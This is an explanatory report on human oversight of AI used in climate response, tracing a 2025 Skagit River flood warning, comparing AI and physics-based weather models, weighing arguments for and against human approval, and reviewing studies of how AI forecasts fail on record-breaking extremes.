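# Human Control of AI Used in Climate Response, and What Regulation Would Require

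## What AI does in climate response and who makes the decision

Climate response is action to cut greenhouse gas emissions, adapt to a changing climate, or warn of weather disasters and recover from them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in all of this work. Weather services use it to forecast storms, and the United Nations uses it to find damaged buildings in satellite images. The *Revised draft technical paper on AI for climate action* (2025), from the Technology Executive Committee of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), lists further uses in power grids, transport, farming and forest protection. By February 2024, 57 developing countries had referred to digital technology in their official climate plans, but only five of those had named AI.

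Human control of such a system means that identifiable people can set its aims and limits, refuse or reverse its outputs, and switch it off. How much control they have in practice depends on the stage of the work at which the AI is used. A flood warning is a useful example because many people handle it before anyone leaves home.

### One flood warning, step by step

In December 2025 an atmospheric river, a long band of very moist air, dropped a foot or more of rain on the Cascade Mountains of Washington State. The Skagit River carries water from those mountains to a low delta of farms and small cities.

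The National Weather Service's *River Forecast Overview*, from a centre that covers much of Texas, describes how staff produce a river forecast. At 6:30 in the morning they collect hourly rainfall data from radar and gauges, and at 7:15 they adjust the national rainfall forecast for local conditions. A river model then estimates how much of the water the soil will absorb and how much will run off, and staff add the water that dam operators plan to release. Between 8 and 9, forecasters review the model's output, change it where their local knowledge gives them reason to, and publish the official forecast. Minutes later, a separate local office reviews the forecast and issues a statement, an advisory or a warning. The cycle repeats every six hours.

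Forecasters have more discretion than this timetable suggests. According to the National Weather Service's *A Brief Overview of the NWS Precipitation and River Forecasting*, they feed 6 to 48 hours of predicted rain into the river model, depending on how much they trust the prediction. They also sometimes hold back a watch or warning even when the public chart for a river shows water above flood stage, typically because the forecast is still too uncertain.

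On 9 December, Skagit County (2025) passed on a forecast that the river would crest at 36.91 feet in Mount Vernon, the valley's biggest city. The National Weather Service had already issued a flood warning. By 5 a.m. the next day, the forecast had risen to 41.54 feet, and the county advised the towns upriver to leave. Later that day the forecast rose to 42.13 feet, and the county told everyone in the 100-year floodplain (land with a 1% chance of flooding in any year) to leave immediately. According to times posted by the Samish Indian Nation, phone alerts went out to the area around Concrete at about 3 p.m. and to West Mount Vernon at about 4:45 p.m. *Washington flooding forces an entire city to temporarily evacuate* (Attanasio and Rush, 2025) reported that National Guard members knocked on hundreds of doors.

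The river crested at a record 37.73 feet, according to Skagit County, 4.4 feet below the forecast that led to the order. Water entered homes in Burlington, and about 1,000 people there had to leave in the middle of the night. Engineers had meanwhile been reducing the river's flow. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Army Corps Regulates Peak Flow to Mitigate Extensive Flooding in Skagit County* describes a cut in the outflow from Ross Dam to 450 cubic feet per second while about 50,000 were flowing in. It is hard to say how much of the 4.4-foot difference the dams explain, because forecasters are supposed to account for reservoir operations in the river model.

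At least four groups of people made decisions here: the river forecasters, the local warning office, the dam managers and the county. The county's decision was different in kind from the forecasters', because officials needed more than a predicted crest to decide whether to move tens of thousands of people. They also had to weigh the risk of a needless evacuation against the risk of a late one.

AI can enter at almost every step before that decision. It can supply the rainfall or river forecast, and it can help write the warning. Intersec (2026), a software vendor, reports that its assistant helps duty officers in England write flood warnings in seconds instead of minutes, under human oversight. According to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), the American weather agency NOAA, the parent of the National Weather Service, put its own AI weather models into service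 on 17 December 2025. That was a week after the Skagit order. A sample map in the CBS News report *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy* shows a forecast of the same storm by one of those models.

### Two kinds of weather model

A physics-based model computes the weather from the equations of fluid motion and heat. A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and calculates how temperature, pressure, humidity and wind change in each. The calculation has to advance minutes at a time, because longer steps make the numerical errors grow until the result is useless.

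An AI weather model learns from past weather data how the atmosphere changes. Engineers give a neural network many pairs of atmospheric states some hours apart, and adjust it until its prediction of the later state is close to the real one. To make a forecast, they start it from today's conditions and feed each prediction back in as the next starting point. Germany's model, AICON, learned from 15 years of global weather data at three-hour intervals, according to Deutscher Wetterdienst's *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026).

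The AI model needs so little computing because it solves no equations of motion during the forecast and moves ahead hours at a time. NOAA's AIGFS covers 16 days in 64 six-hour steps. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, put its computing needs at about 0.3% of those of NOAA's main physics-based model. That figure overstates the saving somewhat, because the AI model's grid is coarser: a quarter of a degree, or about 28 km at the equator, against 13 km. They also compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions to give a range of outcomes. At the same resolution, the AI ensemble needed about 9% of the computing used by the physics-based one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, reports a larger saving for its own system, a roughly 1,000-fold cut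 in the energy used for each forecast (ECMWF, 2025). NOAA's percentages leave out training, as Daryl Kleist, one of its modelling directors, told CBS News.

The AI model still depends on the older physics-based systems. Kleist attributed much of its skill to training on analysis data, a good part of which came from those systems. Canada's weather service has built a hybrid that combines the strengths of both kinds of model. Its AI model, GEML, is better at predicting large weather patterns several days ahead, but it predicts too few variables for daily work and smooths out fine detail. The hybrid therefore nudges a physics-based model towards GEML's large-scale pattern, while the physics-based model computes the heavy rain and storms at smaller scales (Environment and Climate Change Canada, 2026).

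### The main uses and their status in 2026

An AI system informs a decision when a person considers its output along with other evidence. It recommends when it proposes a particular action, and it acts when its output takes effect without anyone's approval.

Weather forecasting is the most established use of AI in climate response, where it informs decisions. Four large forecasting centres routinely use AI, and all four still run their physics-based models.

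| Centre | AI system | In routine service since | Place beside the physics-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS | 25 February 2025 | Runs side by side with it |
| NOAA (United States) | AIGFS, AIGEFS and the hybrid HGEFS | 17 December 2025 | Runs beside it; HGEFS pools 31 AI and 31 physics-based forecasts |
| Deutscher Wetterdienst (Germany) | AICON | 2 March 2026 | Complements the main model, ICON |
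| Environment and Climate Change Canada | Hybrid system with GEML | May 2026 | Steers it at large scales |

ECMWF has since extended its system twice, adding an ensemble of 51 forecasts in July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025) and a second version in May 2026 that also predicts waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). The older models still run, so a centre that switched off its AI could still issue a forecast.

River forecasting with AI is widespread but less settled. Google's public website Flood Hub covers areas where 2 billion people live in more than 150 countries, according to *How governments and organizations are leveraging Google's AI breakthroughs for crisis resilience* (2026), by Matias, a Google vice-president. In June 2026 Google released the code behind it so that national services could train the model on their own river data. The Czech service had already tested the model, and *The next chapter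 in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026) reports that the forecasts were about as good as those of traditional, locally tuned models. ECMWF is more cautious about its own river model, which *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) presents as a possible complement to the physics-based European and global flood systems. Academic critics dispute how reliable Google's model is, notably in *When are AI models ready for deployment* (2026).

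In all these cases the forecast goes to someone who decides what to do with it. In Nigeria a forecast comes closer to triggering the action itself. Aid agencies and the government agreed in July 2025 on a plan for floods along the Benue River that makes money available once forecasts from Flood Hub and the physics-based Global Flood Awareness System pass preset thresholds. Anticipation Hub (2025) reports that the plan released 7 million US dollars that September for preparation and early help, after Nigeria's weather and water agencies confirmed the forecasts. People exercised control when they chose the thresholds and again when they checked the forecasts, but they had made most of the decision two months before the flood.

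After a disaster, AI helps map the damage. UN Global Pulse, the UN's innovation lab, reports that the UN Satellite Centre has used a system developed with Google in 11 emergencies across nine countries since late 2025. When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the system gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings, according to Matias. Human analysts work with the scores, so here too AI informs human decisions. The stakes are still high because, as UN Global Pulse notes, humanitarian agencies widely use such assessments to plan their response and allocate aid.

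Software also searches satellite images for cleared forest or sources of carbon dioxide and methane, and an official or a company decides whether to follow up. They usually have time to check for mistakes, which they don't have during a flood.

AI in power grids can inform, recommend or act. Forecasts of demand or of wind and solar output inform the control room, and other software recommends how to run the network. The UNFCCC Technology Executive Committee also lists real-time energy management among AI's uses. AI that acts is most likely to matter in grids, because some grid decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve each one.

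The committee counts AI's own electricity and water use among the risks to climate goals, but this problem is separate from who controls these systems.

### Who approves, who supplies and who is on duty

An automated system has a human in the loop if no output takes effect until a person approves it. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The Skagit warning had humans in the loop at several points. A grid program that shifts power between lines while a controller watches the screen would have a human on the loop.

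A single organisation can rely on people for some tasks and automate others. Renate Hagedorn, vice-president of Deutscher Wetterdienst, said that advice from people remains decisive in critical situations, while AI helps to produce standard products automatically. The service's computers produce about 100 million maps and charts a year, too many for people to approve one by one. A rule requiring a person to approve every output would stop that work, so a rule has to specify which outputs need approval.

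The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and water, says in *Artificial intelligence* that human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI outputs and turning them into action, and that national weather services must remain the authoritative source of public warnings. WMO is partly defending its members' role, since those services answer to its member states. Its position also matches how the German and American services describe their own practice.

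Responsibility also depends on who built the system and who uses it. The provider builds or supplies an AI system, the deployer is the organisation that uses it, and the operator is the person who works with it on shift, such as a forecaster or a grid controller. At the US National Hurricane Center, Google DeepMind provides one of the best-performing models, the centre is the deployer, and the hurricane specialist on shift is the operator. Dan Brown, who heads operations there, said in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" a storm's predicted track or strength from one run to the next. The specialist decides which models fit the storm and blends them, with live aircraft and satellite data available.

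These roles overlap in practice. Environment and Climate Change Canada built GEML from GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind had published openly, and now uses GEML in its own forecasts. This makes it both provider and deployer, while Google DeepMind may have no part in how the system runs. A county emergency manager has no role in the AI system but gives the order to evacuate.

The argument for regulating these systems rests on three claims. People must keep control of them, including the power to overrule a forecast like the one behind the Skagit order. Someone must test a system before anyone relies on it, as Canada's weather service did for more than a year. Operators must be skilled enough to recognise when the output is wrong.

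## The case for keeping people in control, and the case against

Four arguments support keeping people in control of AI in climate response. Climate decisions trade some people's losses against others'. The people affected need someone who answers to them. Models leave out local knowledge and groups that appear in few records. Some errors are irreversible. The main objection is that people are slow and make mistakes of their own, and in a disaster delay leads to deaths.

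Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, has backed human control in general terms, but the detailed arguments for it come from academics. In 2025 Stiell said that governments must regulate AI and that it should enhance human capacity, not replace it, according to Digital Watch's *UN warns AI poses risks without proper climate oversight*. At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, Stiell called AI "a double-edged sword" whose benefits must outweigh its growing costs, which included higher bills, more pollution and deeper inequality, as reported in eNCA's *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31* (2026). Those concerns relate more to data centres than to who can overrule a flood forecast. Turkey, the host, launched a voluntary AI pledge the same day. Ten of its first 80 endorsements came from countries, and the United States, China and the European Union were not among the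 endorsers.

### Whose losses count

Almost any climate measure burdens some people more than others. The philosopher Coeckelbergh (2020), in *AI for climate*, gives the example of young people in Western countries who face no immediate danger from floods but may have a duty to change how they live for the sake of people in flood-prone areas, the elderly and later generations. Data on who lives on low ground can't settle how much one group owes another, so someone with the authority to decide has to do so.

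Software that searches for the best policy still leaves a choice to make. Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, discuss programs that look for "Pareto-optimal" policies, those where no goal can improve without another getting worse. There are usually many such policies, and to pick one, somebody has to decide how much each goal counts. Machen and Pearce call those weightings "profoundly political" and point out that the public rarely sees them. Computer models already help shape decisions about which places to protect from the sea and which to abandon, and critics say that some of them treat flood risk unevenly along lines of race and vulnerability.

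### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when to act on an uncertain forecast, and it separates the facts in a decision from the value judgments fairly well. If a flood has probability p, acting costs C and avoids a loss of L if the flood comes. Officials who act pay C whether or not it floods, while officials who wait have an expected loss of p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L.

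Suppose evacuating a town costs 2 million dollars and prevents a loss of 20 million if the flood arrives. The threshold for evacuating is then a 2/20, or 10%, chance of flooding. At a 5% chance, waiting has an expected loss of 1 million, which is less than the cost of evacuating, so the town should stay. At 30%, the expected loss is 6 million, three times the cost of evacuating, so the town should leave.

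An AI model can supply p, for example by producing an ensemble of forecasts. The more of these forecasts agree, the more confident meteorologists can be, as the BBC explains. If 5 forecasts out of 50 put water in the town, the raw estimate is 10%. *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, from Britain's Met Office, describes this kind of information as a basis for better decisions about risk. The estimate still needs checking against past results, because floods should follow about one in ten of the forecasts that give a 10% chance. *Harnessing human and machine intelligence for planetary-level climate action* (Debnath, Creutzig and colleagues, 2023) warns that many AI systems are overconfident because they measure their own uncertainty badly. If a model gave 4% when the true chance was 12%, officials who followed the rule perfectly would leave people in the path of the water.

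No model can supply C and L in the same way. The invented figures below show how much the threshold changes depending on what officials count.

| What officials assume | C (million dollars) | L (million dollars) | Warn above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| A higher value on lives lost in the flood | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Lost wages and the danger of moving hospital patients also count | 5 | 20 | 25% |
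| The warning comes too late to save most property | 2 | 8 | 25% |

The totals also don't show who bears the losses. A family that would lose 500 dollars in wages by evacuating, but 50,000 dollars by staying through a flood, should leave once the chance of a flood reaches 1%. A neighbour on higher ground with the same wages but only 1,000 dollars at stake should wait until the chance passes 50%. A single evacuation order covers both households, so whoever issues it decides how to balance their interests.

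A threshold of 10% also means accepting that many evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary, as many as nine in ten when the probability barely meets it. So the Skagit cresting well below the forecast does not by itself show that the county was wrong to order people out. An official has to be able to defend that choice afterwards to people who spent a night in a shelter when they could have stayed home.

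The separation between facts and values is imperfect. Developers commonly train weather models to minimize average squared error. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) notes that this smooths out extreme events. Choosing that target is a judgment about which errors matter, and engineers make it long before an official sees a probability.

### Someone to answer for the decision

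Suppose software ranks districts for new flood defences and one district comes last. Its residents will want to know why, and to reach someone who can change the ranking. But a company wrote the software, an agency chose the data and a consultant set the weights, so each can blame the others. Machen and Pearce describe this as fragmented accountability. They compare it with a state of emergency, in which everyone knows which leader has taken on extra powers, and those powers are supposed to expire. When AI becomes part of ordinary administration, it is unclear who holds the powers, and they are not set to expire.

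Machen and Pearce also cite the British government's use of a predictive model to set A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic had stopped the exams. Students marched against the results and the government backed down. The protest could work because the government was responsible for the model and had the power to drop it. An official who signs whatever the software produces would be easy to blame but would control nothing, so the argument requires the responsible official to have real power over the output.

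Coeckelbergh is also concerned about freedom. Governments and companies could use AI to "nudge" people, for example by arranging what they see in a shop so that they pick low-carbon goods. People keep their freedom of choice, but nudging bypasses their reasoning. Coeckelbergh describes a more extreme possibility, a "Green Leviathan", named after the all-powerful ruler whom Thomas Hobbes thought necessary for peace. An AI system, or a government that relies on one, would force countries and individuals to meet climate goals because they won't do it voluntarily. Coeckelbergh rejects the choice between that and doing nothing, since some European states already restrict some freedom for the sake of the climate and leave plenty of it intact. How much restriction is acceptable remains open, and Coeckelbergh admits that democracies will find it very hard to agree.

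The point about freedom applies better to some uses than to others. An algorithm may influence people's heating or shopping without their knowledge, whereas people who receive an evacuation order know that someone is telling them what to do, and usually who.

### People and places missing from the data

Debnath and colleagues argue that climate AI reproduces the gaps in its data. Debnath said in the University of Cambridge's press release, *Biased artificial intelligence needs human help to avoid harmful climate action* (2023), that digital sources are more likely to reflect the priorities of scientists, professionals and businesses in rich countries than those of Indigenous communities in poorer countries. One of the paper's examples is a plan to cut a southern city's emissions that ignores climate migration and urban sprawl. Another is conservation software that lacks Indigenous knowledge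 and shuts local communities out of decisions about their own land.

The paper also contrasts 98% accuracy for extreme weather in the global North with 60% in the South, but those numbers come from an illustrative scenario. Mozaffari and colleagues cite measurements, which show that the gap is older than AI and that AI has not closed it. One study found that seven-day temperature forecasts in rich countries were more accurate than one-day forecasts in poor ones. Another found that ECMWF's AI model was better overall than its physics-based model, but that wealthier and more densely populated regions gained the most.

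It is less obvious that human control would help. A forecaster in the capital who works from the same few rain gauges as the model would miss the same things. It would help to involve someone who knows something the data lack, such as a village official who has seen that the bridge on the evacuation route is gone, and who can report it in time to affect the decision. Debnath and colleagues propose a "human-in-the-loop" design, using the phrase loosely to mean that people supply missing information and correct the system, not that a person approves every output. Better data collection would address much of the same complaint.

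### Errors that are permanent

A weather service can correct a bad river forecast six hours later, but if a government abandons a stretch of coast and moves the residents away, a correction a few years later will not bring the community back. When a mistake is permanent and better information may arrive soon, it is worth accepting some loss from delay, and a person who can stop the process makes that delay possible. The argument is stronger when many agencies use the same software, because one fault can then cause the same mistake in many places before anybody notices.

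Coeckelbergh quotes a warning from COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, that careless responses to climate change could "devastate entire communities". The same sentence in the COMEST report says that failure to act could be catastrophic, which complicates the argument for human control. Deaths caused by a late flood warning are as permanent as any harm a hasty machine could cause, and delaying a flood warning is usually more dangerous than issuing a false alarm.

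A better rule would require a person's approval for whichever choice, acting or not acting, could be a permanent mistake. A flood agency could let software send an alert by itself but require a person to approve cancelling one. A person would also have to approve destroying a house or releasing water from a dam.

### The case for less human control

On the Skagit, officials had almost twelve hours between the early-morning forecast and the phone alert to West Mount Vernon. A flash flood in a narrow valley may leave an hour. If a duty officer takes 20 minutes to approve the warning, a third of the time to escape is gone, and at night the officer may be asleep or handling three other valleys. The last row of the table shows that delay also raises the threshold for ordering an evacuation, from 10% to 25%, as the loss that people can still avoid shrinks from 20 million to 8 million. If the chance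 of a flood stays at 20%, an evacuation that was well worth ordering before the delay no longer is.

People can also make a good forecast worse. If a system is more accurate than the person checking it, overrides do harm on average unless that person can tell which outputs are wrong. A rule that requires human approval is based on the assumption that supervisors can do this often enough, which has to be tested. Coeckelbergh, who does not want AI to govern anyone, reports the argument that human intelligence alone may not be enough for a problem as complex as climate change. National governments have had decades to cut emissions without AI, and many have left the cuts to others.

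People aren't neutral either. They decided where to put the rain gauges and which diseases to monitor, and the bias in the data comes largely from those decisions. An official may protect the district that votes for the mayor, while a program with a fixed threshold applies it to every district. An auditor can also run the program on a thousand past floods to see whom it fails, but can't test an emergency manager that way.

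Some of the people whose jobs are at stake accept part of this case. McGovern (2025), presenting research on American forecasters, quotes one who was "all in favor" of AI if it offered any advantage, because the point of the job is to save lives. Others worried about rare extremes that seldom appeared in the models' training data, and about losing their place in the forecasting process. In *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate*, McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom (2024) imagine a phone in 2028 that warns of a major heatwave three weeks ahead. That leaves ample time for a person to check the warning, so the case against human approval is about the fast hazards.

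The claim that delay leads to deaths also depends on earlier warnings saving lives. Mozaffari and colleagues find almost no rigorous evidence that AI-driven warning systems improve outcomes such as health, and they note that a precise forecast does little for people without a solid building to shelter in. This weakens the case for speed in the places that most need help, though the lack of evidence doesn't show that the warnings fail.

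People also have to believe the warning. The Met Office surveyed more than 6,000 UK adults about forecasts from physics-based models and forecasts that AI might produce in future. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that around 80% said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, and around 40% with AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, against 45% for AI. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* gives higher figures for confidence, 87.7% against 49.4%, but the gap is almost the same. It also reports that 30% were "very confident" in physics-based forecasts and 11% in AI.

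Many of these people were unsure rather than distrustful. About a fifth answered "don't know" on the accuracy of AI, compared with fewer than 1% for physics-based models, according to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. Of those who gave an opinion, roughly 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate. Edward Pope, who led the research, called the public's attitude "rational scepticism", since the Met Office does not yet routinely use AI-only models in its forecasts and people had little experience to judge by. The reported questions compared kinds of forecast, so the answers do not show whether a human check would make people more willing to trust AI.

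Trust still affects how much good a warning does. After a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, a Met Office survey found that 96% of people in the area knew about it and 97% of those took action, or about 93% of people in the area. In the evacuation example, if half the town ignored the order but buses and shelters still cost 2 million dollars, the loss avoided would drop to 10 million and the threshold would rise to 20%. A faster warning could therefore do less good than a slower one if fewer people trusted and obeyed it.

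### Control through aims, thresholds and limits

Defenders of human control can accept most of this without changing their conclusion. People can set a system's aims, choose the threshold at which it acts, limit what it may do and keep the power to switch it off, without approving each output. Nigeria's plan for floods on the Benue River, which used preset thresholds, worked largely this way. Some power-grid controls act too fast for people to approve each output.

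This reply deals well with the argument about losses. People can debate C and L more fairly in a public meeting well before a flood than in a control room during one, and everyone can see the answer before knowing whose street will flood. If a named official or body sets the threshold and has to explain it, residents also have someone to hold to account.

A threshold set in July takes no account of local conditions, such as a festival that has filled the riverside with visitors or a road that collapsed yesterday. The cost of evacuating people also changes from hour to hour. If the evacuation in the example had to take place at night on icy roads and cost $5 million, the right threshold would be 25%, and a system still using 10% would order people to leave too readily. So people need a way to intervene in particular cases even when the system doesn't routinely need their approval, and someone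 on duty needs the time and information to do so.

Machen and Pearce raise the harder problem that software can narrow the options before any politician sees them. A council that chooses between three coastal plans has little control if the program discarded a fourth because nobody could put a number on what it protected. They recommend treating AI as one source of knowledge among several, letting experts and the public debate its built-in values, and including knowledge that is hard to quantify. These steps all happen before the system runs, so they would slow planning, where there is usually time, but would not delay decisions in the minutes before a flood.

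Setting an AI system's aims and limits amounts to human control only where the people who set them have the right to do so and can stop the system without causing another disaster. The extreme case is solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In computer simulations, climate modellers have used a feedback algorithm that compares the temperature with a target each year and adjusts the amount of reflective material in the upper atmosphere. Nobody would need to approve each adjustment, because the climate responds slowly enough for people to review the algorithm's work. The system would seem well controlled if judged only by its aims, thresholds and limits, but countries would dispute the temperature target. Coeckelbergh points out that geoengineering could benefit the rich countries that use it and harm others through unintended effects,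 and no world body has the accepted authority to choose between them. Switching the system off is also a poor safeguard, since stopping suddenly after years of cooling would let the suppressed warming return quickly.

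## How these systems make mistakes

A person who can overrule an AI system needs some idea of when it is likely to be wrong. An AI weather model can fail because an event is unlike anything in its training data, or because its training led it to blur sharp features. It also tends to be less reliable, and harder to check, where there are few weather stations. Programs that generate text and images can invent things. Someone could also tamper with a system's input data, and then even a sound model would give wrong answers.

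### Weather beyond the record

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Most global AI weather models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model. The training period usually starts in 1979 and covers about 40 years. The equations in a physics-based model apply to storms of any strength, but a neural network relies only on patterns in its training examples, and training can't correct its errors on storms stronger than any in those examples.

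Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They took FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little computing power to train, and deleted every training sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed almost all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. To check whether any errors came simply from having less data, they made a second dataset by removing a random quarter of the samples but keeping the strong storms. For two more datasets, they removed only the strong storms of one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five copies of the model on each of these four datasets and on the full one, making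 25 models in total.

The models were then tested on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. Models trained on data that included strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Models trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023, but every forecast from these models showed the storm weakening at first. Nothing in the output indicated a problem. On ordinary weather around the world, the same models scored about as well as the others.

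Models trained without the strong storms of only one ocean forecast that ocean's strong storms much better, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they matched the fully trained models. Mid-latitude storms, which can have equally low pressure, stayed in the training data but did not help, probably because a different process drives them. So a local record is not necessarily new to a model trained on similar weather from another continent. The experiment doesn't show how often forecasters will meet an event that is new to their model, because it tested only FourCastNet and removed strong storms that real training data contain.

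*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The records are the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 for each grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The comparison covers every case over land in 2020 that went beyond those limits: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these cases because it covers many cells.

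Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks), and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped. The pattern was the same in 2018. There are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well.

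### Newer models do better on heat

Two studies from October 2026 dispute Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, mainly because of how the older AI models make forecasts. Each model gives a single answer, close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C, and that the local record is 41°C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 40°C, below the record, even though the chance of a new record is 40%. On record-breaking days, this forecast is 3 degrees too low on average, and on the hottest days it is 4 degrees too low. Even a perfect forecast of the average would therefore appear to have a ceiling. HRES, by contrast, simulates one possible future, so it can overshoot.

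*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using temperatures over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on lead time, were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the physics-based ensemble. The range was 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for its older WeatherGen. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than any member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures close to the actual one.

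However, weather services rarely use a raw ensemble. When Wessel and colleagues statistically corrected the physics-based forecasts, as many services do, the forecasts missed only 9–16% of the records, about the same as the AI models. The AI models still did better on scores that also count false alarms. The main results used ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the actual weather at a given moment, as the reference. The AI advantage became inconsistent when the reference was ERA5 instead.

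The AI models regained their advantage when the forecasts were compared with thermometer readings at 5,778 stations, but 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the raw physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses may occur because a forecast for a whole grid cell can't capture the cell's hottest spot. For a service that has to issue heat warnings, this miss rate is more important than which model ranks first.

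*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on temperatures and winds that passed the old record by up to two standard deviations (a standard deviation here measures how much the extremes at a place normally vary from year to year). In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18–34% at the old heat record and by 55–62% at the most extreme threshold. But only 28 cases of heat in 2022 were that extreme, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18% worse than the physics-based ones. The AI ensembles did better on the extreme cold that actually occurred, and their results for wind were mixed.

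Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the earlier comparison for 2020, using the same reference data for every model. Whether AI or HRES did better on temperature records depended on which reference they chose, but HRES still did better on the strength of record winds. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports the critics with a different method. After the same statistical correction for each model, AI forecasts contained more information about record-breaking events than physics-based ones did.

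It is no longer safe to say that AI models in general are worse than physics-based models at forecasting record heat. The critics have weaker evidence on wind. They also do not overturn the FourCastNet experiment, because they did not remove extremes from any model's training data. All the copies of FourCastNet were trained by the same method, so averaging can't explain why only the copies trained without strong storms failed so badly. Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, said in a 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. According to Physics World, the team is now also testing AI ensembles, though Zhang notes that some of the newest models are not public.

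### Smooth maps and what they hide

Averaging also distorts the shape of a storm. If a cyclone is equally likely to pass 100 km north or south of a town, the average is a broad, weak storm over the town, which matches neither possibility. Common forecast scores encourage such averaging. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores favor smooth fields and penalize a mistimed event twice, once for missing it when it happened and once for predicting it when it didn't. A blurred forecast avoids the double penalty but hides the peak wind or the heaviest rain, which an emergency manager most needs to know.

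AI ensembles reduce the blurring, since each member can show a different storm, but they still forecast winds that are too weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 forecast location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared. However, it underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. A county using WeatherNext 2 could therefore get a better forecast of where a hurricane will land but a worse one of how much damage its winds will do.

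Good average accuracy can also hide rare failures. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did poorly on storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

AI models are similarly better at forecasting where rain will fall than how much. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) covers the kind of weather that flooded the Skagit. GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS predicted the location of heavy rain better than two American physics-based forecasts. At longer lead times, the AI models underpredicted the largest totals, although the physics-based forecasts were often much too dry as well. Part of the cause is the training data. According to *Improving global precipitation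 forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026), ERA5 has too much drizzle and too little intense rain, and AI models trained on it reproduce both errors. Retraining AIFS on rainfall measured by satellite reduced the problem.

A forecast can also contain winds, pressures and temperatures that are physically inconsistent with each other. Near the centre of a real cyclone, the wind speed and the pressure gradient are roughly in balance. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts did not maintain this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The imbalance was about as large in the fully trained models as in those trained without strong storms, so it does not explain why the latter failed. Other models do better on a related test. In real cyclones, stronger winds go with lower pressure, and Chalumeau and colleagues found almost the same relationship in two AI ensembles, even though their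 storms were too weak.

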